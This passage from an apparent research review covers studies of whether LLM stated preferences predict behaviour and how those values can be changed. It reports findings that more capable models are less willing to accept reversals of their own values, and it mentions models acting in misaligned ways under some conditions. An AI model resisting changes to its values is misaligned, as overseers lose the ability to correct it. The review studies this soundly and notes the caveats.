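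Stated preferences predict some other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models at the UK AI Security Institute. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice is much like answering another question about which option is better, so it makes sense that preferences predicted advice better than task performance.

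To infer a model's preferences from its decisions under uncertainty, an observer also needs to know what the model believes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision. They then find the costs that would best explain the decision, assuming that the model acts on the probabilities it reported. According to Wang and colleagues, the models were only moderately coherent.

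*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, allows for several flaws in how a model plans. Without special instructions, models expressed more concern for others and the environment when asked about their preferences than they showed in repeated games, where their moves favoured their own payoff more. Allowing for flawed planning improved predictions of those moves, so some of the gap between answers and moves may come from poor play rather than different values.

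### Changing a model's values

These experiments don't test for regret. Wang and colleagues could easily test for it by asking a model that had just converted 80 temperatures whether it wished it had chosen 40. An observer would still have to assume the answer was truthful.

Mazeika and colleagues came closer to the endorsement test by asking models about changes to their own preferences. For pairs of outcomes that a model ranked differently, they described a future in which its preference had reversed. The severity of a reversal was the difference between the two outcomes' utilities, so utilities of 1.5 and −0.5 gave a severity of 2. They then asked the model to choose between these futures and other outcomes, and measured whether it liked the severe reversals less.

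More capable models were less willing to accept severe reversals of their values, with a correlation of −0.64 between MMLU scores and willingness. This fits the argument that agents tend to preserve their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values. Zhou and Ackerman cite other studies in which models acted in misaligned ways under some training and deployment conditions.

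A model's dislike of reversals may also have little to do with attachment to its own values. If a model ranks falling poverty far above an asteroid striking the Earth, the reversed future contains an AI that would prefer the asteroid, and the model could object because such an AI would be dangerous. Researchers could separate the two explanations by describing the same reversal in a different AI and checking whether the model objects just as much. The measure also relies on forced choices, so it shows what a model approves of when asked, not what it would do to prevent the change.

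Researchers can also change a model's preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, with six citizens voting on each question, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answers. In forced choices on new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. When it answered open questions, it chose the option with the highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before. Its forced choices were therefore a poor guide to its open answers even before the training.

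Telling a model what to value can be less effective. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of values in its prompt, then tested it on the moral dilemmas. For many models, including those in the Claude family, the choices agreed with the ranking less than they had without it. A model that endorsed its stated ranking and could act on it should have followed it more closely, so these models either did not endorse their rankings, could not act on them, or both.
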